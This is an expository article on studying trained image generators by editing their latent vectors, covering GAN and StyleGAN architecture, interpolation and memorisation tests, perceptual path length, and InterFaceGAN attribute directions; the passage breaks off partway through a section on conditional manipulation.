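# Inspecting generative models by editing latent vectors: what the edits show and what they leave hidden

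## How a generator turns a latent vector into an image

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures resembling those in its training set. Many generators start from only a list of random numbers, called the latent vector. In the simplest designs, the same list always gives the same picture, so a researcher can change the list slightly and see how the picture changes. People have studied generators this way for about as long as generators have existed. "Generative Adversarial Nets", the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), showed handwritten digits turning into one another as the latent vector changed. Working out what such a demonstration reveals about the network is much harder and requires some knowledge of how the network works.

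### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator, G, takes a latent vector z and outputs an image x = G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image, real or generated, and outputs one number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data. The authors compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Formally, the two networks share a single value function, which training pushes up through D and down through G:

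$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The left-hand expectation is highest when D gives real images scores near 1, and the right-hand one when D gives generated images scores near 0. Training alternates between the two networks, with one step for each in the original experiments. Training tends to stall early on because the generated images are so poor that D scores them close to 0. The right-hand term is then nearly flat, and G receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which leads to the same end point but gives stronger gradients early in training.

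In theory, the game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly and D outputs 1/2 everywhere. The proof assumes unlimited capacity, and training is less reliable in practice. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists failure to converge, vanishing gradients and mode collapse as problems. In mode collapse, the generator gives the same output for many different inputs, so two distant latent vectors can produce the same image.

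The prior, p_z, is the probability distribution from which training draws latent vectors. The designer chooses it in advance. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it is usually Gaussian or uniform. The latent space, Z, is the set of all vectors that G accepts.

The training objective V depends on the generator G only through its finished images. No term in V rewards G for giving a particular entry of z a meaning, or for assembling a bedroom out of beds and windows in some middle layer, so any such structure that researchers find is a by-product of training.

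### DCGAN, layer by layer

The original GAN used simple fully connected networks. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) replaced them with convolutional networks and found a design, the DCGAN, that trained stably on most of what they tried. Its generator is small enough to trace from input to output.

The generator starts with a latent vector of 100 numbers drawn from a uniform distribution. A matrix multiplication turns them into a longer list, which the network reshapes into a stack of 4 by 4 grids, called channels or feature maps. Every layer's output is such a stack, and the numbers in it are the layer's activations. Four upsampling convolutions then enlarge the grids to 64 by 64, each doubling the side length. An ordinary convolution slides a small filter over a grid and computes a weighted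 sum at each position; an upsampling convolution computes its weighted sums so that the output grid is larger than the input. Between convolutions, the network rescales the activations to zero mean and unit variance (batch normalisation) and sets negative values to zero. The last convolution leaves three channels, for red, green and blue, and a final function squeezes their 12,288 values into the range from -1 to 1.

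Radford and colleagues found batch normalisation critical because it kept deep generators from collapsing every sample to a single point. The discriminator works in roughly the opposite direction to the generator, using convolutions to shrink an image to a single number. It is not used to generate images after training. Radford and colleagues trained the system on a little over 3 million photographs of bedrooms and, separately, on about 350,000 faces.

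Because the layers run in sequence, one can cut the generator at any of them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, write r for the activations at the cut, h for everything before it and f for everything after it:

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r), \qquad G(z) = f(h(z))$$

If we cut the DCGAN after its second upsampling convolution, for example, r is a stack of 16 by 16 grids. h is the initial projection plus the first two convolutions, and f is the remaining two convolutions. Cutting elsewhere changes h and f but not G. Bau and colleagues call r a representation and each of its channels a unit.

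They also point out that if a church in the picture has a door, r must contain the information that there is a door, because f produces the picture from r alone. No experiment is needed to establish that. The open question is how r encodes the information. A handful of units might respond only to doors, or the information might be spread over hundreds of units that are also used for walls and sky. The same reasoning applies to the latent vector z, which also determines the whole picture.

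### What StyleGAN changes

In a DCGAN, the latent vector enters the generator once, at the first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) changed this arrangement in a model now known as StyleGAN. Much of the later work on latent edits relies on that model.

A StyleGAN latent vector z has 512 entries. Before any image-making starts, a mapping network of eight fully connected layers converts z into another vector of 512 entries, w. The space of these vectors is W, which the authors call an intermediate latent space. The part that makes the image, the synthesis network, then starts from a constant: a 4 by 4 grid with 512 channels whose values training has set and which is the same for every picture. Everything particular to one picture comes in from the side. The synthesis network has 18 layers, two for each resolution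 from 4 by 4 up to 1024 by 1024, and at each of them a small learned transformation turns w into a "style", a scale and a bias for every channel. The layer applies the style through an operation called adaptive instance normalisation:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here x_i is channel i of the activations, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and y_s and y_b are the scale and bias. The normalisation removes the channel's previous mean and standard deviation, so each style controls only one convolution before the next style replaces it.

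The generator can therefore use one w for some layers and a different w for the rest. Karras and colleagues did this with generated faces, on a network they had trained to handle such mixtures. Copying styles from one face into the coarsest layers (4 by 4 and 8 by 8) of another transferred pose, face shape and eyeglasses. When they copied styles into the layers from 64 by 64 upwards, mainly the colour scheme and fine texture carried over.

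StyleGAN also takes a fresh image of random noise as input at every layer. In the StyleGAN paper's experiments, redrawing the noise while keeping w fixed moved individual hairs but did not change the face's identity or pose. Isolating the effect of z requires holding this noise fixed.

Karras and colleagues introduced W because the prior constrains how Z can represent the training data. Suppose the training photographs include short-haired men, short-haired women and long-haired women, but no long-haired men. Vectors drawn from the prior must all give plausible pictures, in the proportions of the training set, so no part of Z can represent the missing combination. The map from Z to hair length and sex has to bend around the gap, and an edit meant to lengthen the hair may also change the sex of the face. When an edit meant for one property also changes others, the properties are called entangled.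 The distribution of W is whatever the mapping network produces, so W can leave a hole where the long-haired men would be and keep its directions straight. Karras and colleagues expected training to favour a straightened W because realistic images should be easier to produce from one, but the paper doesn't prove this. In two measurements, one based on interpolation and one on labelled attributes, the W of their finished model did better than the Z of a conventional generator.

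Splitting this architecture into h and f works well at W, provided the noise stays fixed. The mapping network is then h, w is r, and the synthesis network is f, although Karras and colleagues use the letter f for the mapping network. At a later layer, the activations alone can't serve as r, because the remaining layers also need w, which keeps entering as styles. The point about the church door then holds only for the activations, w and the remaining noise taken together. De Mitri and colleagues recount that StyleGAN2 changed the synthesis network to remove droplet-shaped blemishes, and StyleGAN3 changed it again to stop fine detail from sticking to fixed pixel positions.

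### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which also generates images by passing a random vector through a network, here called the decoder, but is trained differently. A second network, the encoder, takes a real image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the latent vector z. During training, z is drawn from that distribution and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from it. The objective combines reconstruction quality with a penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions close to the prior, a standard Gaussian. To generate a new image, one draws z from the prior and decodes it. For an existing photograph, the encoder gives a distribution over latent vectors. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so finding the latent vector for a given photograph takes a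 separate search, known as inversion.

A diffusion model generates an image in many steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a network to predict the noise in a corrupted image. To generate an image, they started with pure Gaussian noise and removed a little of the predicted noise at each of 1,000 steps, adding some fresh noise at every step except the last. The starting noise contains as many numbers as the image, which is 196,608 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 512 in StyleGAN. The fresh noise also affects the result, so *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) argues that no single latent space exists under this kind of sampling. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a deterministic sampling method, in which the starting noise alone determines the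 image and can count as the latent vector. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, use "latent" differently. They run the denoising on a compressed code from an autoencoder instead of on pixels, and "latent" in the name of their method refers to that code. Their models can also take a text prompt, which enters the denoising network at its intermediate layers, so the noise is only one of two inputs that a researcher might change.

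GANs have lost the lead they had when research on latent edits took off. Rombach and colleagues wrote in 2021 that GANs' good results were mostly confined to data of limited variety, such as faces, and that diffusion models already set the standard for generating images by class. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes GANs' state-of-the-art results in the past tense. A 2025 survey by De Mitri and colleagues still credits GANs with superior performance over other generative methods in many image tasks, while calling their training notoriously unstable. That claim does not specify the other methods, so it is weak evidence about how GANs compare with diffusion models. The survey does show that researchers are still working on GANs, with small training sets as one of the open problems. GANs also remain convenient for experiments on the input because they turn a short vector into a finished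 image in one quick pass.

### Outputs, inputs and the layers between

Methods for studying a trained generator require different degrees of access. The one that requires the least is to sample many latent vectors and look at the resulting images. This can reveal that a model never produces a certain kind of scene, or that its faces are all young, but it doesn't involve experimenting on any single image.

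If one can also choose the input, one can change a particular z to z′ and compare G(z) with G(z′). This is called a latent edit. It is a controlled experiment because the weights stay the same and only the change in z can cause the change in the image. Edits to w are usually called latent edits too, although the network computes w rather than receiving it as input.

Someone with access to the generator's layers can record r, the activations at an intermediate layer, while the network generates an image of a door. They can also overwrite part of r and use the remaining layers, f, to compute the image from the edited activations. *GAN Dissection* reports experiments of this kind.

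Bau and colleagues distinguished their work from earlier research, which they wrote "manipulates latent vectors and observes how the results change accordingly." This describes the usual practice fairly well, but citing Radford and colleagues as an example was a little unfair, since the DCGAN paper also reports removing feature maps inside the generator. A latent edit compares the images f(h(z)) and f(h(z′)), but the experimenter doesn't see the intermediate representations h(z) and h(z′). This leaves open what latent edits can establish about h and f.

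## Interpolation between latent vectors

The simplest latent edit is to move from one latent vector to another in small steps and generate an image at each step. This is interpolation. On the straight path between z₀ and z₁, with t running from 0 to 1, the vectors are

$$z(t) = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

Goodfellow's generated digits turned into one another along a path between latent vectors. Radford and colleagues used such paths to check what a model had learned. They reasoned that sharp transitions suggest memorisation, because a generator that had stored training images would jump from one to the next. They inferred that the model had learned relevant representations if objects appeared and disappeared while the image remained a believable scene.

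"Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks" presents a grid of generated images as evidence that moving through the latent space produces smooth transitions. The grid was made by interpolating between a series of nine random latent vectors, and every image could pass for a bedroom. In one row, a windowless room slowly acquires a giant window. In another, something that looks like a television turns into a window.

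The DCGAN paper gave other arguments that its network had not memorised the training images. Radford and colleagues removed about 275,000 near-duplicates from the bedroom photographs before training, and they showed samples from a network trained on each photograph only once. They chose not to use the common check of finding the nearest training image to each generated one, because a small shift of the picture is enough to make the check miss a copy.

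Interpolation nevertheless became a common test. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) described it as a frequent way of showing that a model has not simply memorised its examples, and *Realism Index* (Struski, Tabor and colleagues, 2019) still described it that way.

### The test on medical time series

*Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch, 2017) gives the most explicit version of the reasoning. Hyland and colleagues trained GANs on several kinds of time series, including the vital signs of 17,693 intensive-care patients, where a generator that memorised its data would leak private records. If most of the latent space maps to training examples or close to them, the output along a smooth path should look like the closest training example and hardly vary until the path enters the "attractor basin" of another example,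 where the output switches. They took pairs of training examples, searched for the latent vectors that came closest to reproducing them, and interpolated between those vectors. They found that the output changed steadily, without switching.

The example Hyland and colleagues show comes from a synthetic set of smooth random curves, each 30 points long, rather than from the hospital data. Data of this kind also gave the least reassuring result in a statistical test of whether generated samples resemble the training set more closely than they resemble held-out data. A low p-value would point to memorisation. The average was 0.40 for the intensive-care data and 0.07 for the smooth curves. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.07 is close to it, and failing to detect memorisation does not show that there is none. Hyland and colleagues claimed no strong privacy guarantee from these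 tests and went on to try a training method designed to provide one.

### Why straight paths leave the prior

A straight path also has a geometric fault, unrelated to memorisation. If a latent vector has d independent entries from a standard Gaussian, its squared length is the sum of d squares that each average 1, so its length is close to √d. The standard deviation of the length stays near 0.7 as d grows. With 512 entries, a typical vector has length 22.6, and nearly all vectors fall between about 20.5 and 24.7.

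Each entry of the midpoint between two such vectors is the average of two independent numbers and has half their variance. The midpoint's length is therefore close to √(d/2), or 16, roughly nine standard deviations below the typical length. White pointed out this problem using a 100-dimensional space, where the length falls from about 10 to about 7, a drop of over four standard deviations. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) worked out the general case in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* and found that the statistical divergence between the squared lengths of ordinary vectors and those of midpoints grows in proportion to d.

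Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Transport Maps for Distribution Preserving Operations on Latent Spaces*, showed that the midpoint of two vectors drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional cube is atypical of the prior, even though it is also in the cube, where every point is equally likely. In high dimensions nearly all of the cube's volume lies at about the same distance from the centre, and midpoints lie much closer in. With 100 entries drawn uniformly between -1 and 1, a typical vector has length 5.8 and a typical midpoint 4.1, a gap of more than six standard deviations. The DCGAN had a 100-entry uniform prior and its bedroom walks followed straight lines, so midway between each pair of vectors the generator received inputs of a kind it had almost never encountered in training.

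How much this harms the image varies from model to model. Agustsson and colleagues generated images from midpoints between latent vectors and rated them by Inception score, which uses an image classifier and is higher when images are recognisable and varied. Across four datasets, images from midpoints of two vectors scored 4 to 17% lower than ordinary samples, and those from midpoints of four vectors scored 7 to 29% lower. Icons and bedrooms generated along straight paths were visibly blurrier and less saturated. Faces had the largest drop in score, but the difference was barely visible. The scores for faces are doubtful because the classifier was trained on general photographs of objects.

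Kilcher and colleagues tested the hardest case, in which two vectors lie on exactly opposite sides of the origin and the straight path between them passes through it. With a Gaussian prior, the faces near the middle of the path were badly distorted, and the discriminator's ratings, averaged over 1,000 paths, dropped sharply there. In low-dimensional spaces, straight paths gave satisfactory images.

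A bad image halfway along a straight path may therefore mean only that the generator never trained on such inputs. This problem makes a good generator look worse than it is, so it doesn't weaken the evidence from the DCGAN bedrooms, which looked plausible anyway.

### Spherical interpolation and its alternatives

White proposed following an arc instead of a straight line. Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, comes from computer animation, where it smooths rotations. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, the path is

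$$\mathrm{slerp}(z_0, z_1; t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_0 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1$$

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so θ is close to 90 degrees. At the midpoint the formula gives each vector a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, which restores the lost length. White's DCGAN examples show weak images at the centre of the straight paths but not at the centre of the arcs.

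Slerp corrects the average squared length of the midpoints but doesn't reproduce the prior exactly. Agustsson and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the straight path that does. Finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another is the subject of optimal transport, and for a Gaussian prior the answer is a simple division:

$$\tilde z(t) = \frac{(1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2 + t^2}}$$

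If z₀ and z₁ are random draws from the prior, every point on this path has the same distribution as they do. For a uniform prior, the correction replaces each entry separately with the value that has the same rank under the prior.

In practice, the two corrections give very similar results. On bedrooms, midpoints scored 3.90 with slerp and 3.89 with the transport correction, compared with 3.57 for linear interpolation. The results are similar because, for perpendicular vectors of equal length, both formulas trace the same arc and differ only in speed along it.

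Kilcher and colleagues objected to using arcs at all. An arc between distant vectors is long, and in their experiments it often passed through realistic faces that had little to do with either end. It is also unstable when the vectors are nearly opposite, because a tiny change in one can send the arc round the other side of the sphere. They changed the prior instead, drawing the direction of z at random and its length from a distribution with much more probability near zero. With generators trained this way, images changed smoothly along straight lines, with ordinary-looking, forward-facing people near the middle. Whether a straight line is a fair test therefore depends on the prior.

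Some generators, including StyleGAN, avoid the length problem by rescaling every input vector z to a fixed length before using it. The straight line and the arc then produce the same sequence of images, though at a different pace, because rescaling moves each point on the line onto the arc. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) explains that slerp is used with normalised vectors because it keeps the points in between normalised.

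### Perceptual path length

Even on a path that stays within the prior, equal steps in z don't produce equal changes in the image. For a very small step, the change in the image is approximately the step multiplied by the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of its rates of change at that point. The Jacobian varies from point to point, and at a given point, steps in some directions change the image far more than steps in others. In *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models*, Feiszli (2017) studied two variational autoencoders that generated handwritten digits from latent vectors with 100 entries. Around a typical point, no more than about 14 independent directions changed the output appreciably.

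Karras and colleagues turned the unevenness into a score for StyleGAN, the perceptual path length:

$$l_Z = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,d\big(G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t)),\; G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t+\epsilon))\big)\right]$$

To compute perceptual path length, one draws two latent vectors and a random position t on the arc between them, generates images at t and t + ε, where ε is 0.0001, and measures the perceptual distance d between the images. The score is the average of d/ε² over many draws, and lower is better. Dividing by ε² accounts for the step size, because d is a squared difference and halving the step divides it by about four. The distance is usually LPIPS, which, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) explains, compares the activations that two images produce in an image-recognition network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A second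 version, for StyleGAN's intermediate space W, interpolates along straight lines because the vectors there are not normalised.

Perceptual path length is closer to an average squared speed than to a length. If v(t) is the speed at which the image changes and L is the total perceptual length of the path, the mean of v² equals L² plus the variance of v. A path therefore scores well when the image changes little overall and at an even pace. A generator that holds one image and then switches abruptly to another scores badly, as it should in a test for memorisation. But a generator that makes the same image for every z scores zero, the best possible score, so a low score means little unless the images are also good and varied.

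*ISF-GAN* (2021) points out that the score measures only tiny steps and adds a second measure computed along the whole path. Researchers still use the original score. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025), for example, computes it for a kind of diffusion model, using evenly spaced positions instead of random ones to make the calculation repeatable. Researchers also watch interpolations as videos, which make it obvious when texture sticks to fixed pixel positions.

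One can also search for the path along which the image changes least. Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022), in *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that such paths can be smooth but unrealistic. In a toy example with data along a two-dimensional spiral, the shortest paths left the spiral and crossed regions without data, and on a face generator they produced blurred faces. Petzka and colleagues added a penalty wherever the discriminator scored the image low, which kept the path among realistic images. Struski and colleagues also optimised paths to be both realistic and short.

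Methods that optimise the path between latent vectors make better-looking transitions, but they weaken interpolation as a test. A straight line or an arc is fixed before anyone sees the images, whereas an optimiser searches for a smooth and realistic route. Finding one shows that at least one such route exists, but gives little information about the rest of the latent space.

### A generator trained only to reproduce its training set

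The experiment in *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) gives good reason to doubt how much smooth interpolation proves about whether GANs generalise, although the paper lists it first among three strong signs that they do.

They wanted to know whether the success of GANs came from the adversarial game or from the convolutional networks that play it, so they removed the game. Their method, Generative Latent Optimization (GLO), has no discriminator. It gives each training image xᵢ its own latent vector zᵢ and adjusts the vectors and the generator's weights θ together to reproduce the images as closely as possible:

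$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\min_{z_i}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(z_i),\,x_i\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ measures the difference between the reconstruction and the original. After each update, the method rescales any vector longer than 1 to length 1. The generator had the DCGAN architecture, and the training sets included about 200,000 celebrity portraits and 3 million bedrooms.

GLO interpolates smoothly between two assigned vectors, although nothing in its objective rewards a good image at the points in between. Bojanowski and colleagues compared its paths with crossfades between the pixels of two images. The difference was clearest in the middle, where a crossfade shows two faces on top of each other. On GLO's paths, faces slowly rotated from one pose to the other.

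Some of the smoothness probably comes from the network, since a convolutional generator of limited size tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. Some may also come from the vectors' starting positions. Bojanowski and colleagues took these from a principal component analysis of the images, a standard compression method that already places similar images close together.

GLO stores a latent vector for every training image and was trained only to reproduce those images. It doesn't purely memorise them, because a hundred numbers can't hold every detail of a photograph, and it may well have learned something general about faces. Its reconstructions are imperfect, although the version trained on squared error had lower error than the GAN, the autoencoder and principal component analysis on all five datasets. If a model trained this way passes the interpolation test, passing can't rule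 out that a generator reproduces its training images.

### A generator known to have memorised

The test can still be useful if models that have actually memorised their training data fail it. Feiszli deliberately built such a memorising model by training a variational autoencoder on only 100 handwritten digits, and compared it with one of identical architecture trained on 60,000. Between two digits of the same class, the well-trained model's output changed smoothly. The overfitted model's output stayed fixed on the first digit, crossfaded to the second in the middle, and then stayed fixed again, much as the "attractor basin" argument predicts.

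Feiszli wanted a number instead of a judgement by eye, so he computed how densely the model's outputs are packed at each point of the path:

$$\tilde p(x) = \frac{p(z)}{\prod_{\sigma_i \neq 0}\sigma_i}$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the Jacobian, the factors by which the generator stretches small steps in different directions. Where the generator maps a large region of latent space to almost the same image, these factors are small and the density is high. A memorising model has high density at the training images and very little between them. Feiszli joined each training image to its nearest neighbour and calculated the "dip", the sum of the log-densities at the two ends minus twice the log-density at the midpoint. A positive dip means that outputs are sparser in the middle. The average dip was 1.07 for the overfitted model and -0.242 for the other.

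The sign separates the two models, but the average dip is modest. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 1.07 means the midpoint density is about 59% of the geometric mean of the two ends, whereas Feiszli describes huge dips on individual paths. The average may be smaller because of a pitfall he mentions, that a path can pass close to a third training image, which raises the density in the middle. A model with 100 training images is also an extreme case. The experiment shows that interpolation exposes heavy memorisation in a small autoencoder, whose training compares its outputs directly with the training images. A GAN's generator is trained only through the discriminator's output, and Feiszli thought direct memorisation was less of a concern there.

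### Counting how many images a GAN can make

A GAN can also fail by producing too few different images, which no single path would reveal. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, summarises a theorem showing that a good value of the training objective does not guarantee variety. If the discriminator has size p, the objective can come within ε of its best value even though the generator makes only on the order of p log p / ε² different images.

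Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a way to estimate how many distinct images a generator can make. It relies on the birthday paradox, which is that two people in a group of only 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. In general, a sample of about √N items from N equally likely ones will probably contain a duplicate. The researcher generates a batch of s images, has a program flag the most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any pair shows the same image. If batches of that size usually contain a duplicate, the generator can make roughly s² distinct images.

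*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that a batch of about 400 faces from a DCGAN trained on celebrity photographs contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that the model produces about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 202,599 photographs in the dataset. The estimate is rough because a GAN's outputs vary continuously, so someone has to decide when two faces count as the same. It can also be far too low if the generator produces a few images very often and a huge number of others rarely. Arora and Zhang regard such an imbalance as itself a failure of training.

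A generator with a limited range of faces can still produce smooth paths by morphing gradually between them. The birthday test also doesn't detect copying, because it only compares generated images with each other. If a generator can produce only 160,000 distinct faces, it's still possible that none of them are in the training set.

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) looks more directly at how close GAN samples lie to the training data. The experiment used artificial data with 1,024 dimensions, drawn from three Gaussian clusters, and varied only the number of training examples. The samples lay farther from the training set when the set was smaller. This is some evidence against copying, since a small set would presumably be easier to copy than a large one. But the GANs trained on less data were also worse in general, so the extra distance may reflect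 poor samples rather than new ones. The result also may not hold for photographs, which are very different from Gaussian clusters.

### What a smooth path rules out

If the images along an ordinary path change gradually and stay realistic, the generator doesn't jump abruptly between stored images, at least along that path. The images also show that it has learned something about how real scenes vary. In the DCGAN's images, a window grows in the wall, whereas in a blend of two photographs it would fade in.

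A path between two random latent vectors will almost certainly miss a copy of an individual training image, because the region that reproduces that image may take up a minute share of a 512-dimensional latent space. Starting from training examples, as Hyland and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because the copies would then be at the ends of the path, and smooth changes in the middle don't show whether the ends are copies. A hospital that wants to know whether anyone could recover a single patient's record from the generator needs to search for that record specifically, using inversion.

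A smooth path also does not show whether the growing window depends on a few units or many, since both could produce exactly the same sequence of images.

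## Vector arithmetic and labelled attribute directions

Interpolating between two random faces changes hair, age, pose and background together. To study one property at a time, researchers look for an attribute direction, a direction in latent space along which one nameable property of the image changes. They found early examples by adding and subtracting latent vectors.

### Adding and subtracting faces

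Radford and colleagues borrowed vector arithmetic from language models that represent each word as a vector. In some of these models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is closest to the vector for "queen". They tried similar sums on the latent vectors of faces generated by their model, DCGAN. To get a smiling man, for instance, one can take the vector of a smiling woman, subtract that of a neutral woman, add that of a neutral man, and feed the result to the generator.

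Radford and colleagues found that arithmetic on latent vectors gave unstable results when they used one face per concept. When they averaged the vectors of three faces for each concept, the arithmetic consistently produced the expected faces. The same arithmetic on pixels gave noisy, overlapping faces because the pictures didn't line up. They also built a "turn" vector from averages of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding it in steps to the latent vectors of random faces reliably turned the heads.

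Averaging helps because three smiling women differ in hair, lighting and much else, and the average keeps what they share while shrinking the rest. It may also have helped by keeping the result near the normal length of a latent vector. Combining three independent vectors triples the variance of each entry, which makes the result about 1.7 times as long as an ordinary latent vector. If the entries of the originals lie between -1 and 1, about a third of the new entries fall outside that range, where the generator was not trained. An average of three vectors has a third of the variance, so a sum of three such averages has roughly the normal length again. Some of the instability without averaging may therefore come from leaving the prior, as on straight interpolation paths.

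A successful sum shows that the difference between two groups of faces has much the same effect when added to a third group. Pixels don't have this regularity. But the evidence is a few chosen examples, with no success rate. White also noted that the same three terms can describe adding a smile to a man or turning a smiling woman into a man, so a correct result doesn't isolate a direction for smiling. The regularity doesn't depend on adversarial training either, since Bojanowski and colleagues found similar arithmetic in their GLO models, which have no discriminator.

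White worked with larger groups. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, and models with an encoder can convert each photograph into a latent vector. The attribute vector is the mean latent vector of the photographs with the attribute minus the mean of those without it. It also works as a simple probe. The dot product of a face's latent vector with the smile vector gives a smile score, which correctly classified faces as smiling or not smiling 87% of the time in a variational autoencoder and 68% in a GAN with an encoder. Always guessing "not smiling" would be right about 52% of the time.

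### How InterFaceGAN finds a direction

Without an encoder, a GAN offers no latent vectors for labelled photographs. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, labelled generated faces instead, whose latent vectors they already knew. Their method, InterFaceGAN, became a standard baseline for later work. They applied it first to PGGAN, a generator that takes its latent vector only at the first layer, as the DCGAN does, and that had learned from a high-resolution version of CelebA. The procedure has five steps:

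1. Train an attribute classifier on CelebA's labels. It predicts smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, plus the positions of five facial landmarks, from which one can calculate whether the head points left or right.
2. Draw 500,000 random latent vectors, generate a face from each, and score every face with the classifier. The number is large partly because this generator rarely produces glasses.
3. For each attribute, rank the faces by score and keep the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest. Faces in the middle of the ranking, such as middle-aged ones, are those the classifier is most likely to get wrong.
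4. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70% of these faces. It receives only the 512 numbers of each latent vector and looks for a hyperplane, the high-dimensional equivalent of a flat plane, that separates the two groups with the widest margin.
5. Take the vector n of length 1 that is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and edit a face by moving its latent vector along n:

$$z_{edit} = z + \alpha n$$

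A positive α adds the attribute and a negative α removes it. The method assumes that the attribute score rises in proportion to nᵀz, the signed distance of z from the hyperplane.

The edits worked on all five attributes. Although the SVM was trained only to classify poses as left or right, moving along the pose direction turned the head continuously and produced profile views that are scarce in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues also used 4,000 hand-labelled bad images to find a "quality" direction that repaired some faulty faces.

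### What the accuracy figures measure

Shen and colleagues tested each hyperplane on the 6,000 extreme faces they had held back and on the 480,000 faces outside the extremes.

| Attribute | Accuracy on confident faces | Accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The confident faces come from the top and bottom 2% of the ranking, which leaves out every borderline case. On the whole set, the hyperplane must also sort borderline faces, and the labels it must match are the classifier's predictions. In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the study that adds a full analysis of StyleGAN, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) suggested that wrong labels on ambiguous faces may explain the lower figures they found in StyleGAN's Z.

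But a gap of this size doesn't require wrong labels. Suppose that the age score and the position along n follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.71. They then place a face in the same half about 75% of the time, as in the table, but about 99% of the time among the top and bottom 2%. In this example, position along n accounts for only half of the variance in the score, and there is no sharp boundary between young and old. So the accuracy on confident faces is weak evidence for a clean dividing plane, and the figures for the whole set are more informative. Pose does well even on the whole set. The 80.1% for eyeglasses may be no better than always answering "no glasses", which would also be right most of the time.

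### Angles between directions

If two attribute directions point partly the same way, an edit along one also moves the face along the other. For directions of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Shen and colleagues compared these cosines with the correlations between attribute scores across all 500,000 generated faces. The positive directions point toward older faces, male faces and faces with glasses.

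| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Pose and smile were nearly perpendicular to everything else, with cosines between -0.10 and 0.04, and their correlations were just as small.

This agreement follows from the linear assumption. If the entries of z are independent standard Gaussians, then for any two directions of length 1

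$$\mathrm{corr}(n_1^\top z,\; n_2^\top z) = n_1^\top n_2$$

If scores rise in proportion to distance, the cosine and the correlation are the same quantity. Their agreement supports this assumption, but the angles add little to what one could learn by counting how many generated men wear glasses. Shen and colleagues also found that the correlations in generated faces were very close to those in the real photographs. So the angle between the gender and eyeglasses directions mostly reflects who wears glasses in the training set.

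The cosine between two attribute directions also can't show whether editing one attribute affects the other more than the reverse, because it is the same in either order. Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 faces along each direction and scored the results again with the classifier, a test they called re-scoring. In PGGAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, while ageing a face hardly changed the eyeglasses score. One likely reason is that the eyeglasses score stays near zero until glasses appear, whereas apparent age changes gradually.

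### Removing one attribute from another

Shen and colleagues proposed a simple correction for overlapping directions, which they called conditional manipulation. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, one subtracts from n₁ the part that points along n₂:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

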